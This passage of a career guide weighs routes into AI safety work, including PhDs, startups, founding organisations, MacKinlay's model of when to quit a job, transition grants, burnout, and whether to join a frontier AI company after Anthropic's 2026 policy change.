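A doctorate suits people who want to choose research questions for a living. Adam Gleave, who co-founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads, who set a project's direction. He thinks many complaints about doctorates apply to any path with open-ended research, but he doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles in the field. 80,000 Hours says engineering jobs are often better preparation for people who mainly want to run experiments.

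*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, argues against doing one. A doctorate takes three to seven years, and students may wait months to find out whether a project worked. They often work alone, perhaps meeting once a week with a supervisor who knows little about their topic. They learn late, if at all, which problems matter inside AI companies, and can't study the inner workings of the most advanced models. The writer became unhappy and unproductive, and says studies support the view that doctorates can harm mental health.

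Distance from frontier models matters more for some topics than others. In the discussion, the writer called the lack of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can test many ideas on small models and do good work on interpretability, benchmarks or finding flaws in models. But someone with more computing power has to like an idea enough to try it at a larger scale. The writer also regularly dropped ideas that seemed too expensive.

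Employers care less about doctorates than many students think. Anthropic reports that about half of its technical staff don't have one, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. A doctorate is essential for becoming a professor and can add credibility in policy. It can also solve a visa problem, because it offers several years of stable employment. One commenter called a PhD the easiest research funding to get for someone who doesn't already have a doctorate, and noted that students can do fellowships along the way.

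The writer who quit also gives an argument for doctorates that applicants may overlook. A student who works on safety in a university department is more likely to add to the field than someone who joins a safety nonprofit, because the department might otherwise have given the place to someone with no interest in safety.

Getting into a PhD program also takes time. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, applications close almost a year before the program starts, so people who apply this winter would begin around September 2027. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that machine learning applicants would probably need a few publications and good academic references, and that some would first have to spend a year or two as research assistants. Someone without publications or references could be five to eight years from finishing a PhD.

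Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that training doubles what someone gets done in a year, and that without a doctorate they could start useful work in six months. A five-year doctorate that starts in September 2027 ends about 5.75 years from now. If AI takes over the work in *T* years, the doctorate leads to 2(*T* − 5.75) years' worth of work, compared with *T* − 0.5 without it, so it is better only if *T* is more than 11. If students also do useful research during the doctorate, and each year of it counts as half a year's work, the doctorate's total rises by 2.5 and it is better if *T* is more than 8.5.

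A doctorate is the better choice under Erdil's median forecast of 2040 but not under the AI Futures Project's. 80,000 Hours argued in 2023 that personal fit probably matters more than timing, partly because students can drop out if AI advances faster than they expected. At the time, it thought transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. The argument about dropping out still holds, but people who expect AI to take over research within three years need a stronger reason than fit to start a doctorate now.

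Much of the remaining risk comes from the supervisor. Some professors have little time, and others hire students for a project that a grant has already defined, which removes the freedom that makes a doctorate attractive. Applicants should ask current and former students how often they meet the supervisor and what happened the last time they proposed their own idea. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* (Bhalgat, 2025) also recommends talking to recent graduates and researchers in industry. Working first, as Bhalgat did for two years in Qualcomm's AI research group before starting at Oxford, is a good way to find out whether you want to do research or just feel comfortable at university.

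*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* suggests applying even if a doctorate isn't your first choice, because many people finish a programme like MATS without firm plans, and a doctorate is often better than researching alone. This makes sense if the applicant treats the offer as one option among several. The writer who quit a doctorate had decided, before starting, to reconsider later, and says this made leaving easier.

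### Joining a startup

Rohan, the other hypothetical engineer, has applied to Goodfire as a research engineer. Joining a startup suits people who like varied work and can cope if the company closes or changes direction. The hiring process is much like that for any other direct application. A small team may give a newcomer more responsibility than a large one, but it may also provide less supervision. That is a serious disadvantage for Rohan because he hopes to learn how to choose experiments.

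Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares safety startups with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow by giving people reason to trust it. The comparison works best when the problem harms the customers themselves. A bank will pay to stop its AI agent leaking data, but it has less reason to pay for research on a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

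Commenters on Kidd's essay worried about this too. One wrote that it is very hard to find ideas that both advance AI safety and attract venture capital, so founders may build whatever looks good to investors. Another was much more pessimistic than Kidd about seven young organisations, including Goodfire, and offered to bet on how they would turn out. Commenters also disagreed about companies that sell safety-related training environments to AI developers. One saw this business as a typical way for a startup to drift from its purpose, while another thought it was useful, though less so than most technical safety work.

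Rohan can ask Goodfire who its customers are, what they pay for and how long the company's money will last. He can also ask about a recent case where a customer and the research team wanted different things. If he gets the job but spends his first year only on features unrelated to understanding models, he should look for another employer, even if the company is doing well.

### Founding an organisation

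MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety or security startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. Kidd has also described this group as having founded organisations "or teams", which could include teams inside existing companies. Some alumni may have co-founded the same organisation, so there may be fewer organisations than founders. The figure suggests that founding is fairly common among MATS alumni, but it doesn't show how likely an attempt is to succeed, because it excludes startups that closed.

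In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd argues that more people should found AI safety organisations. He reports that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers it placed in the field was growing by a factor of only 1.25. At those rates, applications would rise almost sixfold in three years while the number of researchers roughly doubled. New organisations could provide some of the missing jobs, but Kidd thinks potential founders choose research because researchers get more status and often better pay. He admits to a conflict of interest, since he runs an organisation he helped build, and says he has less evidence than he would like.

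A commenter added that a new organisation might never exist without its founder. This is the best reason to take founding seriously, but it applies only if the organisation does something useful that nobody else would have done. The objections mostly concern that condition.

One experienced commenter said founders need time in the field first, because they constantly make hard decisions without a mentor. A bad decision may not show up for years, since a nonprofit has no customers to stop buying. The same commenter thought most attempts to start interpretability organisations would probably fail, and struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo had one when it started. Others warned against founding a fifth evaluations company when METR already exists, and said that someone who only wants the field to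 grow could help a large organisation hire.

In response to the claim that great founders succeed without help, Kidd points to Y Combinator, an incubator whose support has produced some great startups. He also says that without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. These are good reasons to offer founders more support, but they don't show that someone new to the field should become a founder.

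For those who are ready, Kidd lists Halcyon Futures, Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator, Fifty Years' 5050 AI programme and Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme. Y Combinator has funded several AI security and interpretability startups. Nonprofit founders can apply to Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which has had a funding call that covers new organisations. Companies with a plausible source of revenue can approach venture capitalists or individual investors. In autumn 2026, MATS offered a track for generalists who want to launch new safety initiatives.

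Before applying to any of these, a founder needs a specific problem that existing organisations are neglecting, and at least one co-founder who knows the field well enough to recognise a bad plan. Failing to find a job isn't a good enough reason to start an organisation. After months of applications and courses, five of the 18 experienced professionals had begun building projects independently, some by registering organisations or launching consultancies. One interviewee feared that this would produce many disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow.

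Founders can test an idea before giving up a salary. They can write a one-page plan that names the intended users, then ask five of those users whether they would try a rough version next month. If all five like the plan but none will commit to a date, the founder should keep the job and look for another problem.

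## Whether and when to leave a job

Ines earns £75,000 a year as a software engineer and has done her monitoring project and applications in the evenings. If she resigned, she could apply to more places and spend longer on each application, but she would lose her salary, with no guarantee of getting it back.

Dan MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) models the decision to leave a job as a gamble. In the model, someone leaves a stable job and applies to existing AI safety organisations until they get an offer or reach a time limit. If they get no offer, they return to their old job.

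### When an attempt breaks even

MacKinlay measures everything in dollars of donations, so that he can add pay to the good someone does at work. The model needs these numbers:

- *c* is the yearly cost of being out of work, mostly lost pay.
- *s* is the yearly gain from the new job: the good it does, adjusted for any change in pay and donations.
- *λ* is the number of applications that employers decide in a year.
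- *p* is the chance that each one succeeds.
- *ρ* is the discount rate. Someone who expects the gain to last about three years, perhaps because AI will then take over the work, would use 1/3.

A gain of *s* a year is worth *s*/*ρ* in total when the new job starts. Offers arrive at a rate of *λp* a year, so searching brings in *λps*/*ρ* a year on average and costs *c*. The expected value of the whole attempt is

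*D* × (*λps*/*ρ* − *c*)

where *D* is the expected length of the search, discounted in the same way. With a limit of *ℓ* years, *D* is (1 − e^(−(*ρ* + *λp*)*ℓ*)) / (*ρ* + *λp*). This is always positive, so the attempt is worth making whenever the part in brackets is positive. Setting that part to zero gives the break-even chance per application:

*p* = *cρ* / (*λs*)

Suppose that being out of work costs an engineer $150,000 a year. A safety job would pay $60,000 a year less than the old one, but the engineer values the work at $110,000 a year, so the yearly gain, *s*, is $50,000. If the gain lasts about three years, getting the job is worth $150,000. If employers decide 24 applications a year, each application costs $6,250 in time out of work, so the engineer breaks even at a 4.2% chance of success per application. At that chance, six months of applying leads to an offer only 39% of the time.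 The attempt breaks even on average, but it will probably fail and cost $75,000.

A smaller gain changes the result a lot:

| Yearly gain | Break-even chance per application | Chance of an offer in six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2.1% | 22% |
| $50,000 | 4.2% | 39% |
| $25,000 | 8.3% | 63% |
| $10,000 | 21% | 92% |

Expecting AI to advance quickly also raises the break-even chance, because the gain lasts for less time. The break-even chance is 1.25% if the gain lasts ten years and 12.5% if it lasts one. People who want to resign because time is short are therefore assuming that a year's work now is worth much more than a year's work later. That may be true, but they should include the difference in *s* and check whether it is large enough.

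MacKinlay warns that treating applications as independent is optimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that employers want the engineer, in which case each application has an 8.3% chance of leading to an offer, and that otherwise no application will succeed. The average chance per application is still 4.2%, but the chance of an offer within six months falls from 39% to 32%, and the attempt now loses about $12,000 on average. The engineer would find a job quickly if employers were interested, and would otherwise spend the full six months without getting an offer.

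### What the field gains from one more applicant

A good bet for the applicant can still be a loss for the field. MacKinlay's second model counts only the good that people do. It leaves out pay because the money lost in a pay cut stays with someone else. The model assumes a fixed number of jobs and employers who always pick the best candidates, so each extra applicant adds one more failed attempt and helps only if they are better than someone the employers would otherwise have hired.

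The size of that benefit depends on how unequal the candidates are. Suppose there is one job, and the average applicant would do $100,000 worth of good in it each year. MacKinlay compares an exponential distribution, in which candidates differ moderately, with a Fréchet distribution, in which a few can be far better than everyone else. For a Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2, the comparison looks like this:

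| Differences between candidates | Applicants | Best applicant | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | $519,000 | $419,000 | $100,000 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | $749,000 | $649,000 | $100,000 |
| Extreme | 100 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Extreme | 1,000 | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |

The person hired adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done in the same job. When applicants differ moderately, a larger pool raises the quality of the runner-up as much as that of the person hired, so this difference doesn't grow.

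Most applicants can't tell beforehand whether they are the best. With 100 applicants, one more applicant adds about $1,000 a year on average if applicants differ moderately and $5,000 if they differ extremely. Alice, the engineer in MacKinlay's example, donates $18,000 a year, so six months out of work costs her charities $9,000. If the benefit of a better hire lasts three years, it covers that cost only when the differences are extreme. With 1,000 applicants, it doesn't cover the cost in either case.

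MacKinlay says nobody has measured how unequal candidates are. The recruiter for ML4Good thought that the top three of 15 participants often outdo the other twelve combined. That impression is consistent with extreme differences between candidates, but also with an exponential distribution, under which the top three would do half the good.

He also argues that too many people will apply even if they all understand the model, but his calculation compares a single application with a full year out of work. He finds that one more application is worthwhile for Alice if it adds $690 a year in expected gain, while the field loses $18,000 in donations for each year she is out of work. Over a full six-month attempt, Alice gives up $25,000 and her charities lose $9,000, so she has more reason to hold back than the field does. A better reason to expect too many applicants is that people tend to count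 all the good they would do in a job, even though the runner-up would have done most of it.

The model also leaves out some ways an applicant can help. If a post would otherwise stay empty, a good applicant who fills it contributes the full value of the work. This is most likely in roles that employers struggle to fill. But employers often misjudge candidates, which makes a larger pool less useful than in the model.

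### How far to trust the result

The value of the work is the least reliable number in the formula. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a calculator that assumes, among other things, that each doubling of safety staff reduces the risk by 7%. The calculator's creator would act on a comparison between careers only if one career came out at least about five times better. If the engineer's estimate of *s* is wrong by a factor of five, the break-even chance could be anywhere from 0.8% to 21%, so the formula can rule out a bad plan but can't settle a close decision.

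Comparing options in dollars also hides disagreements about what is worth doing. One reader of MacKinlay's essay was considering AI safety work but donated only to animal welfare, so a move would reduce funding for animal welfare and add work on AI safety. MacKinlay replied that he had avoided this problem by converting everything into donations.

MacKinlay points out that the model is more favorable to leaving for people early in their careers. If being out of work costs a recent graduate $30,000 a year and nothing else changes, the break-even chance falls to 0.8%. The model is probably too optimistic for people with more to lose, because it treats their last $10,000 of savings like any other $10,000 and assumes their old job will still be there. If the engineer needed three months to find another job, a failed attempt would cost a further $37,500.

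### Trying without resigning

The formula compares resigning with not trying at all, but people can also apply while they have a job. Ines could fit Apollo Research's seven or so hours of tests and interviews around her work.

Suppose she can send one application a month with a job and two without. Being out of work would cost her £75,000 a year, and she puts the yearly gain from a safety job at £25,000, so the formula gives the same 4.2% break-even chance. But resigning would add only 12 applications a year, and those have to justify the whole cost, so her real break-even chance is at least 8.3%. Resigning makes sense only if it lets her apply far more often or greatly improves each application.

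Whether Ines applies before or after resigning also matters. If she resigned before sending any applications, and no offer could arrive for ten or eleven weeks, a 39% chance of success within six months would fall to about 25%. MacKinlay likewise recommends applying for a few jobs before leaving the current one.

If evenings aren't enough, a four-day week for six months would give her about 200 hours and cost £7,500 before tax. Unpaid leave is better for a fellowship. Three months would cost £18,750, but LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, so the net cost would be under £4,000. She could return to her job afterwards, but she should get the return date in writing before she accepts a place. She should also check whether her contract restricts outside work or gives her employer the rights to her code.

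People who can't get leave may still be able to keep the option of returning. It helps if a former manager says "we'd have you back", though a hiring freeze could prevent their return.

### Savings, family and visas

Runway is how long someone can live without a salary. Ines has £30,000 in savings and spends £2,500 a month, which gives her 12 months. She can't use all 12 trying to move into AI safety. If she allows four months to find an ordinary job afterwards and keeps two months' money for emergencies, she has six months left.

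With a child and a higher rent, she might spend £4,000 a month. The same savings would last seven and a half months, leaving only six weeks for the attempt, which is less time than most employers take to make an offer. She should then keep her job while she applies, or wait for a fellowship that pays enough. A partner's income can change this conclusion, but the partner should agree beforehand on how much of the savings to risk and when the attempt ends.

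On the SuperDataScience podcast, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recommends making a plan A, a plan B of nearby alternatives, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong. For Ines, plan Z is another fraud-detection job. She can test it by asking two recruiters how long the search would take and whether a six-month gap would matter.

Visas can rule out resigning. Someone whose right to live in a country depends on their employer may have to leave soon after the job ends, and unpaid leave can also cause visa problems. They should talk to an immigration adviser before giving notice. A grant is unlikely to replace an employer's sponsorship, because grants usually aren't employment. A doctorate or a fellowship that supports visas may be a safer way to move into the field.

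### Transition grants

Some funders pay people while they move into the field. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration, for applicants in any country. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* are for people ready to work full-time on the transition, and its *Grants* page also lists smaller Rapid Grants for projects and testing ideas.

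Older guides often recommend the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that its managers are stepping back and spending its last money. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications from individuals but concentrates on people starting something new. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, which lets several funders share the cost of a project. Lightcone Commons can also fund individuals, and expects to hold a funding round about every three months.

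| Grant | Size | Time to a decision | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | A promising next step, which can include time to explore |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | No full-time or part-time job alongside |
| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the budget | Aims for 6 weeks | The applicant can't get enough money elsewhere |
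| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | Slow at first, with no target yet | An early-stage project related to powerful AI |

BlueDot Impact has awarded 1,359 Rapid Grants totaling $4.3 million, about $3,200 each on average, and 84 Career Transition Grants totaling $5.3 million, about $63,000 each. None of these funders gives an acceptance rate, so it would be unwise to resign expecting a grant. But applying takes little time. The application for BlueDot's Career Transition Grant takes about 45 minutes, and Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget and a CV.

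BlueDot Impact asks grant recipients for weekly updates and takes back any unspent money if they get a full-time job. It generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, and it can't send money to some countries, including India and China. Coefficient Giving funds degrees, but may reduce a grant if the recipient finds other income. Ines could keep a four-day job on a Rapid Grant but not on a Career Transition Grant. With either grant, she should find out how much tax she would owe before deciding how much to ask for.

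A grant can make leaving a job much less of a gamble. If the engineer in the earlier example received $60,000 for six months, the yearly cost of being out of work would fall from $150,000 to $30,000, and the break-even chance from 4.2% to 0.8%. There is still a cost to the field, since the funder could have spent the money on someone else, but the funder has at least compared the applicant with others.

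Coefficient Giving's profiles of past recipients include examples of how a grant can help someone change careers. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree that a grant paid for, and later joined UK AISI. Bryce Cai planned to use his grant period for introductory safety projects, but switched to an internship at SecureBio that became a full-time job. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient Giving chose these stories, so they don't show how often a grant leads to a job.

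MacKinlay advises people not to quit their jobs if they fail to get a transition grant from Coefficient Giving. This is sensible for anyone who would use up most of their savings by quitting, but a refusal is weak evidence about ability, because Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising applicant who could get the money elsewhere. In May 2026, it also began several weeks of evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot, so refusals from both around that time may reflect one judgement.

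### Burnout and a date for review

In *AI chased me from academia*, a physicist describes trying to work out how long a career in physics could last. They checked whether Moore's law was slowing down, worried whenever Nvidia's share price moved, and snapped at people who had done nothing wrong. The physicist now describes this as "less 'superforecaster', more 'mental health crisis'". Someone in this state should put off resigning if they can, because they can still resign in a month, but resigning now could leave them without a salary.

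Career advice can make the pressure worse. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* argues that AI safety advice is meant to serve the cause as well as the reader, and that this "can easily burn people". Advisers may encourage many people to try because a few will do very well, while those who fail bear the consequences themselves. It's reasonable to ask an adviser what happened to the people they encouraged who didn't get a job.

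Poor sleep, dreading work that used to be interesting, and being unable to take a day off without guilt are signs that someone needs a break. Taking a break is easier while earning a salary. People who have already left their jobs can plan a week off every two months and include the cost in their budget for moving into AI safety work.

A review date also protects people from continuing just because they have already given up so much. Rejections are evidence about an applicant's later chances, but MacKinlay's basic formula ignores this, so it implies that anyone who was right to start is right to continue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that employers want a particular applicant, and that each application has a 12% chance of success if they do and none if they don't. The average chance is 6%, which is above a break-even chance of 4.2%, so the applicant should start. After five rejections, the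 chance that employers want them has fallen to about 35% and the average chance of success to 4.1%, so they should stop, even if they had planned twelve applications and still have savings. Reaching several final interviews would be a good reason to continue, as would a new project that fixes a weakness employers had mentioned.

As with tests of skill, it is easier to choose the rule in advance. Someone who has left a job could hold the first review after three months and start looking for ordinary work on a fixed date, even if safety applications are still pending. They can end that search if a safety offer arrives.

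### Helping without changing jobs

Someone who stays in their job can still do useful work. Ines could maintain the evaluation she submitted, give newcomers feedback on their projects, or persuade her employer to test its AI agents more carefully before giving them access to customers' accounts. Perhaps only an insider could do the last of these.

Ines could also keep her job and donate. She takes home about £4,500 a month, so over the six months she might have spent on an attempt, she could give away £27,000 and be no poorer than if the attempt had failed. MacKinlay concludes that donating is probably better in many versions of his model, unless candidates differ enormously and the person deciding is one of the best.

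That conclusion depends on how much the field needs money. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give, and expects good organisations to become scarcer than funding. If so, each donated dollar will achieve less, and the same safety job will be worth more in MacKinlay's units. New organisations would also create jobs, which his model leaves out. EA Funds argues that small, early donations are still valuable because organisations must exist before they can use larger sums. EA Funds is raising money for this purpose, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is plausible.

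Choosing a fund is unusually hard at the moment. Both funds that Giving What We Can relied on for reducing catastrophic risks are closing, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the money received since October until it finishes new evaluations in early 2027. Donors who don't want to wait can give to the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, though Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated either. Someone still deciding whether to leave a job loses little by waiting a few months to donate, since they could use the same savings to live on after leaving.

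Ines decides to keep her job while she applies. She asks her manager about three months' unpaid leave in case she gets a fellowship, and applies for a Rapid Grant to pay for computing. She will resign only for a signed job offer, or for a Career Transition Grant if she has a specific project that she can't finish in the evenings. She will review the plan at the end of June 2027. If no employer or fellowship has interviewed her by then, she will stop applying for the rest of the year, keep maintaining her evaluation and donate a tenth of her salary.

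## Whether to work at a frontier AI company

Ines has applied to Anthropic Fellows, and her shortlist includes an agent-monitoring team at a frontier AI company. Either could lead to an offer, and she hasn't decided whether to accept one. She worries about misaligned AI, and one of these companies could be the first to build it.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to work at a frontier company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and left the industry. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He argued that researchers there see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,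 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at over 10% within a decade and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed at Anthropic and wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence about incentives than about misconduct. Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon had been there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so his sincerity is hard to doubt, but his prediction could still be wrong.

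### What people can do from inside

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) draws on three surveys of experts. It concludes that working at a frontier AI company is the best option for some people but that some roles could be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

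The most concrete benefit of working at a frontier AI company is access to unreleased models, along with more computing power, more information and often stronger collaborators than staff would have outside. Ines could test a monitor on the agents that will need monitoring, instead of on 400 old logs. Some outside organizations, such as UK AISI, also get part of this access. Working inside helps most with research on the newest models, and much less with theory or experiments on public models.

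Employees can also influence systems that many people use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how it should behave. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, raises a good objection to his own job. Most of the risk from misalignment may come from systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving it won't help much. He gives this some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. Similarly, an engineer may improve a product that millions of people use without reducing the main danger.

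Some people join a company hoping to raise its standards. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Eleven other companies now have one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic's policy influenced other companies, but a new engineer is unlikely to write the next one. 80,000 Hours thinks that wanting to change the culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, since internal complaints and resignations often make no difference or backfire. They sometimes work, though, and 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return.

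The last benefit is that people learn more about how AI companies build models and make decisions than they would almost anywhere else, and the company's name helps on a CV. However, governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's past at a company, especially if the candidate still owns shares in it. Moving to one of these organizations is still possible. Jade Leung, for example, led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of UK AISI.

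### What speaks against joining

80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, recruitment and marketing, speed up AI progress. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world.

One main reply is that slower progress now could mean faster progress later, because the supply of chips would keep growing and companies could suddenly use them all. The other is that a careful company at the front can do things that a careless one wouldn't, such as sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. Carlsmith accepts the second reply. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in that destruction, but he feels worse about the world when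 he imagines it without Anthropic.

He cautions that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which for some might be safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business. This second caution seriously weakens the argument, because having a careful company in the lead matters most when being careful is expensive.

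Joining can also lend a company credibility. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People who share that view don't want safety researchers' names to reassure the public. Carlsmith responded to this concern by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic along with his reasons for joining. Few newcomers have enough readers for that to work, but their names also provide less reassurance. Still, each safety-minded person who joins may make the next one easier to recruit. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, but he joined because he thought his particular job was better there.

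High pay puts pressure on people's judgement. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that they had hardly ever noticed their equity affecting what they argued for internally. Another reader rightly pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee admitted to other biases, such as wanting to keep a stable, high-status job, and thought these mattered far more than the equity. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security, and to give it up if he later concludes that he should.

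Colleagues may change someone's views even more than money does. 80,000 Hours expects most managers to be honest about the good they think their company does, but notes that companies select people who believe in them. It recommends keeping close friends outside the company. New evidence from inside the company might also be a good reason to change one's mind, so the aim is to keep hearing objections from people who don't depend on its success.

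Finally, employees may not be free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry. Carlsmith agreed terms with Anthropic before he started. He needs approval to publish about his own work there, but can write about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A less well-known applicant may have less power to negotiate, but can still ask for the rules in writing.

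### What changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. It then dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

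Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred honesty to a pledge it wouldn't keep. Earlier versions of the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the revision, admits that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have corrected that impression, and object that the company will still mostly assess itself.

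This weakens the case for raising standards from within. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, so an employee who wanted a delay could cite a rule. For the strictest future safeguards, the employee can now cite only industry-wide recommendations and nonbinding goals. However, staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted risk reports, and anyone can report a suspected violation anonymously. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July, so applicants should read the current version.

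In July, employees of the frontier companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates this a little, since the signers wanted the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. The signers wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which Anthropic had also argued in February.

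The letter shows that employees can take a public position together, but not how well companies tolerate dissent, because Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it, and the signers asked nothing of their employers. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government.

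On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, using its safety reputation to attract staff and investors, and quietly weakening its pledges. They say Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Anthropic did not make the February change quietly, since it announced it with a long explanation, but the change did weaken its pledges.

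The signers include safety researchers such as David Krueger and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links to e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Some signers run other AI companies. The statement contains no advice on whether to work at Anthropic, and people with such different aims probably wouldn't agree on what a safety researcher should do instead.

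An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan later that month that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", and wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. That doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic is racing to build something it considers dangerous. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Outsiders would find a promise like this hard to check, but Anthropic's critics can't show that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't. Someone who thinks it would be safer has a strong reason not to help Anthropic succeed.

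### How much depends on the role

Some jobs at a frontier AI company are worth doing even for people who distrust it, while others make sense only for people who want it to succeed.

| Role | Best reason to take it | Best objection | How much the company matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Can study the newest models and share the results | More controllable models are more useful, which can speed up AI | Somewhat, because it decides what to publish and act on |
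| Security | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model | Protects a company that is still racing | Little |
| Production safety | Improves systems that people already use | A more reliable product brings in customers and investment | A lot |
| General model training | Teaches rare skills | Speeds up AI directly | Almost entirely |

The objection that alignment research can speed up AI development has a historical basis. Training models on human ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but arguably sped up the field by making them more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. It is more confident that security work is beneficial, however responsible the company is.

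In 2024, 80,000 Hours also thought that work after the main training stage, such as fine-tuning, did less to speed up AI than building larger models. That is now a weaker defence of production safety work, because the companies use their own agents for AI research, and making those agents more reliable can help produce the next model sooner. The same concern applies to Ines, because a good monitor would let a company give its agents more freedom. She thinks companies will do that anyway, so she would rather they had a good monitor.

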